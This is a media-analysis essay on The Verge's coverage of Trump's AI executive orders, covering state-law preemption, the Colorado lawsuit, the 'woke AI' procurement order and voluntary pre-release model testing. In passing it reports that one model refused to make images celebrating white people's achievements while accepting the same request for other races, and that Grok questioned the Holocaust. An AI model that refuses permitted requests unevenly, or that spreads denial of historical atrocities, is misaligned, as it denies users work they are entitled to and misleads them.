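The order only required the FCC to hold a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Verge's report on the signing began its quotation at "adopt", which made adoption sound already decided. In the September remarks that Nguyen quoted, Carr argued that the FCC has authority to step in when state law effectively blocks the deployment of "modern infrastructure". A law about what an AI developer must publish is a very different kind of law.

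The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a law preempting conflicting state laws. The proposal could not include preempting state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, or state governments' own use of AI, along with "other topics as shall be determined". These exemptions apply only to the proposal, so the order does not bar the task force from suing over a child safety law, although Sacks promised at the signing that the administration would not push back on those laws.

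### What The Verge reported on the day of the signing

The Verge's *Trump signs AI executive order pushing to ban state laws* is more careful than its headline. Its second sentence explains that the order cannot by itself override state laws, and it correctly ties the exemptions to the order's recommendations. The legal site Lawfare was less careful in the subheading to Arroyo (2025), *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, which described the order as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state rules.

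The article calls the final order "largely the same" as the draft. That is fair for the order's mechanisms, since the sections on the FTC and FCC hardly changed. But the White House had removed its attack on California, whose law the draft called "complex and burdensome" and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. It had also added the exemptions, which The Verge described without saying they were new. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) also describes the two versions as similar but reports both changes.

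| | Draft of November 19 | Order of December 11 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws criticized | California's SB 53 and Colorado's AI law | Colorado's AI law |
| Targets of the task force | State AI laws | State AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
| Sacks's role in the review of grants | None | Agencies must consult Sacks |
| Who drafts the proposal to Congress | Sacks and the head of legislative affairs | Sacks and Kratsios |
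| Exemptions from that proposal | None | Child safety, data centers, states' own use of AI, others to be decided |

The table is also relevant to Nguyen's column because it shows that the signed order gave Sacks one more formal role than the draft had, even after the criticism of his influence.

The Verge quoted the order and one of Trump's posts, but no outside expert. A constitutional lawyer would have been useful, because the article states without qualification that a moratorium passed by Congress would have been constitutional. That is probably right for a law that sets national rules for companies, but less certain for one that only bans state legislation, since the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws.

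### One rule or fifty

At the signing, Sacks argued for a single national rule, in remarks that Hendrix reported but The Verge did not. "We have over 1,000 bills going through state legislatures to regulate AI," Sacks said, adding that more than 100 had already passed. "You've got 50 states running in 50 different directions, it just doesn't make sense." He called the result "a confusing patchwork of regulation". According to the order, the patchwork is hardest on start-ups, which can less easily afford to track every state's rules.

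This argument has some merit, since a company that sells hiring software nationwide would rather comply with one law on discrimination than with several that define it differently. But Hendrix notes that critics dispute the figure of 1,000 bills, and most bills never become law. The argument about start-ups doesn't apply to SB 53, whose main duties fall only on large developers. Trump made an even weaker argument when he complained that companies would need "50 different approvals from 50 different states", because California's and Colorado's laws do not require a company to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

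Supporters of state laws argue that Congress has not written a national rule, so overriding those laws would leave people with little protection. None of the three Verge articles quotes a governor, attorney general or state legislator making that case. Advocacy groups emphasized it on the day of the order. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said in a statement that the order was "displacing states from their critical role" in keeping AI safe and fair, and that Congress had rejected the same policy twice. Some of Trump's supporters agreed. Axios reported that populist conservatives had sent the White House two alternative drafts that week. Bannon, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president.

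New York was an early test of Bullock's prediction of a chilling effect. On the day Trump signed the order, Governor Hochul proposed cutting the RAISE Act down to something close to California's SB 53. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) suggested that this might be a first case of a state backing off, and noted that the White House had just dropped its criticism of SB 53. The timing suggests a link, but the industry had been campaigning against the RAISE Act anyway.

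### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Challenge to Colorado AI Law* (2026). xAI sued Colorado on April 9 over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the department made its first move in court on April 24 by asking to join on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the first time the department had intervened in a case against a state AI law.

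The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, rather than relying on interstate commerce or preemption, the two grounds that the order spells out. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, which the department said pushed them to discriminate. The law also exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination", and the department called this exemption unlawful favoritism. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, accused such laws of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

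No judge has ruled on that argument in the Colorado case. The April 27 order that stopped Colorado from enforcing its law followed a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. They expected legislators to replace the law. Weiser was "already skeptical" of it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted.

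Colorado replaced the law in May, but the lawsuit wasn't the only reason. The original bill's sponsor was discussing a draft replacement in March, before xAI sued, according to the regional news site Rocky Mountain Voice. The administration kept using the old law as an example after it was replaced. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal singled out the law in July, two months after its repeal.

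The suit could still affect the new law. Under the agreement, Weiser must first finish writing detailed rules, and xAI then has 28 days to ask for an injunction. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Weiser scheduled a hearing on the rules for October 26 and that enforcement remained suspended as of early October.

The Justice Department backed xAI again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). xAI argued that the ban violated free speech. On September 4 a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

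### Congress tries again

Trump unveiled a "comprehensive national legislative framework" for AI in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the proposals that followed in Congress combined limits on the states with federal duties for AI companies.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections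 for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026).

That headline is too broad, because the suspension covers only state laws "related to AI development", as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) put it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers and would be the obvious targets, while a law on how employers use hiring software might survive. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and an AI safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

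Senate negotiators considered going much further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws.

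These terms came from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, and the senators had not published any text. If the account is right, preemption had come to require much larger concessions. Even under SB 1047, California would have had to sue to enforce its ban on risky releases.

The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns in public. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by September 16 the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue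 under the new Congress, but think Congress could also pass a federal standard.

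## Trump's orders on what AI models say and how they are tested

Besides the order against state AI laws, Trump signed two orders that deal directly with AI models. On July 23, 2025, he told federal agencies not to buy models with an ideological slant. On June 2, 2026, he invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The Verge's three main pieces on these orders are Robertson's analysis of the July order, Nguyen's newsletter column on the White House's growing interest in testing, and Feiner's news report on the June order.

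### Robertson's analysis of the "woke AI" order

The July order covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Under the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). An Associated Press story in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), described the order as the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behavior of AI.

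The order applies only to what the government buys, but Robertson argued in *The White House orders tech companies to make AI bigoted again* that it would affect everyone's chatbots. Nearly every large American developer of consumer chatbots has federal contracts or wants them. Robertson's examples were Anthropic's Claude Gov, OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, and the $200 million defense contracts that OpenAI and xAI had each recently received. These companies do not firmly separate their government models from the ones they sell to businesses and the public. Changing a model's politics reliably is also slow and expensive. Robertson concluded that companies had a strong incentive to adjust their main models to please the administration.

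Robertson considered an obvious workaround, in which a company could sell the government a special version of its model with a few hidden instructions added. Robertson doubted that this would protect the company, because officials angry about something a consumer chatbot wrote might not care that the government used a different version.

Robertson also accused Trump of the same political engineering that his order condemns. One of the order's examples is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse images of Vikings, popes and America's founders. Google had added a filter to make images more varied and counter an older bias in the opposite direction. It quickly fixed the mistake. Robertson illustrated the older bias with Bloomberg's 2023 description of pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which women were "rarely doctors, lawyers, or judges", while "men with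 dark skin commit crimes". The order omits both that bias and an incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok questioned the Holocaust.

The complaint about one-sided examples is fair, but Robertson's analysis is selective too. It leaves out the clearest example of unequal treatment that the order cites, a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements while accepting the same request for other races.

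Robertson interviewed nobody for the piece. The only outside expert it quotes is Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, who had told The Washington Post that AI free of ideological bias is "impossible to do in practice". The main argument is a prediction about what AI companies will do, so the lack of comment from any of them is a gap.

### The case for the order

Trump defended the order at the summit where he signed it, saying the government would "deal only with AI that pursues truth, fairness and strict impartiality", according to WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. The order presents the rule as the government's choice as a customer and states that Washington "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. It forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model, but allows the model to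 express them when a user asks. Robertson quoted both limits and thought companies would be foolish to rely on them, given Trump's history of accusing Google of rigging search results.

A third limit, which Robertson did not mention, weakens the argument more. A company can satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about its model's ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Disclosing a prompt costs far less than retraining a model. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, so some of the work under those $200 million defense contracts may be exempt.

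However, disclosure does not excuse a violation of the truth-seeking principle. If an agency cancels a contract because a company has broken the rules and failed to fix the problem, the company must also pay for removing its model. Robertson could have cited that penalty as evidence of the pressure on companies. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) also raised the broader concern, arguing that the administration's ideological expectations would hold back AI development and threaten free speech.

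### What agencies had to ask for

The detailed rules came on December 11, 2025, three weeks late and on the same day as the order against state AI laws. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued them in a memorandum to agencies. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and the memorandum doesn't mention DEI anywhere else. Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

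- the developer's policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system around it or its data, typically covering training, known risks and test scores
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of any tests for political bias. It can also ask what the company changed to comply with the rules of governments other than the US federal government, such as Colorado's or the EU's. The memorandum leaves it to each agency whether to ask for bias tests, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* went too far in reporting that sellers would have to measure and disclose political bias.

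Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They need to change existing contracts only where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director renews it. In Lawfare that March, Merve Hickok criticized the memorandum for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

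These rules mostly require paperwork, and a company could probably meet them without retraining its models. It is unclear whether any developer changed its consumer chatbot because of the order, so Robertson's main prediction remains unproven. It would also be hard to disprove, because companies update their models often and could make such a change quietly. Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance suggests that AI companies won't accept every government demand to win federal contracts, though that dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's AI, not the model's politics.

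### Nguyen's column on the turn toward testing

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By May 2026 the White House was planning to review powerful models before release. Nguyen's Regulator newsletter column *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* attributed the change to Anthropic's Mythos model, regulation in other countries, and Sacks's departure as Trump's AI adviser.

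Mythos is the best supported of these causes. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell then called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) and Platformer also treated Mythos as a main reason for the White House's turn. Platformer's writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

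There is less evidence that foreign regulation influenced Trump's orders. The June order discusses cyberattacks and the theft of American technology, but not other countries' AI laws. When Trump spoke about foreign competition in May, he argued that a review system should not get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks left in late March, shortly before the Mythos announcement, so the timing fits Nguyen's account. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also described Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, taking control of AI policy from Sacks and other advisers with Silicon Valley ties, but it included public opinion among the reasons, which Nguyen did not. Seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their community, and two-thirds told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most Republicans agreed. With midterm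 elections coming in November, public opinion could have pushed the White House toward some oversight even without Mythos.

### The signing that Sacks helped stop

The events of May 21 are hard to reconcile with the headline's claim that Sacks "crashed and burned." Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity that afternoon, and the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Officials had negotiated the wording for weeks. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in.

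*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official as saying that Sacks had phoned Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice and slow American companies down. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also joined the last-minute push, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favored voluntary vetting. Sacks had lost a job but could still reach the president, and in June he still co-chaired Trump's council of science and technology advisers, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The Verge's November headline about Sacks had also been premature.

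The draft was mild. Most of it concerned the government's own computer security, and the section on testing ruled out a mandatory license. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged that a 90-day review would be a real burden on a company in a fast-moving race, but argued that the cyber risks justified it. They also warned that without a settled process, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

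### Feiner's report on the June order

Trump signed a revised version twelve days later. Feiner reported that companies could choose whether to share their models up to 30 days before public release, and could get confidentiality protections if they did. The earlier version would have had them share models 14 to 90 days before release, according to a New York Times report that Feiner cited.

Under the text of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government may instead get access to a model up to 30 days before its developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses. The government could therefore see a model more than 30 days before the public does.

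Feiner's report also leaves out that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The report mentions that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. The order does not name CAISI, though a reader of the report might assume that it would run the new system too.

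The order is voluntary, with no requirements for developers and no penalty for staying out. Biden's order had required developers of very large models to report their safety test results. Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on testing authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Feiner reported this clause, and the article's subheading made clear that companies could choose whether to take part.

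Sacks praised the signed order and denied that it would become "an 'FDA for AI'", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. In a post on X, Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing system. NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site, quoted the post in a sympathetic account, *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Sacks was right that the order creates no such system, but "forbids" slightly overstates the clause, which only limits what officials can read into that section and would not stop Congress or a later order from requiring licenses. Sacks also said the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". That limit isn't in the text, and because the tests are classified, outsiders will find it hard to check whether officials follow it.

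Feiner's article includes direct comment from two advocates of stronger rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that "the White House is officially Mythos-pilled", meaning that it now took the model's dangers seriously. The other was Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had also spoken to Nguyen for the November column. Both welcomed the order and urged Congress to make protections mandatory. The article has no comment from Sacks, from any AI company, or from anyone who thought the order went too far or did too little. Like Robertson's analysis, it does not mention Vox Media's licensing agreement with OpenAI.

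Other outlets reported a wider range of reactions. Anthropic called the order "an important step", according to the AP story. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", in a post quoted by California Insider. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little interest in regulating AI, which casts doubt on the idea that Mythos had changed the White House's position. A critic quoted by Tech Policy Press raised the opposite concern to Sanders's, calling voluntarism a "continuing fiction" that could give officials more control over AI, including its content.

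The Verge soon published a story that supported that last objection. In June, Field reported that the administration had phoned Anthropic on a Friday and given it 90 minutes to shut down access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or face export controls. The account came from one unnamed person who took part in the negotiations. If it is accurate, the government could put strong pressure on a company outside the voluntary system, and companies deciding whether to share a model would have reason to consider that.

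Companies reviewed a draft of the testing framework at the White House on August 4, three days after the order's deadline. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would show the details only to selected companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI developers were unhappy.

### The September accord

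On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a broader set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The companies promised to supervise themselves through internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The June order instead covers the government's access to companies' models.

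The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

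The Verge does not appear to have published a news report on the accord, although Nguyen's subscriber newsletter may have discussed it.
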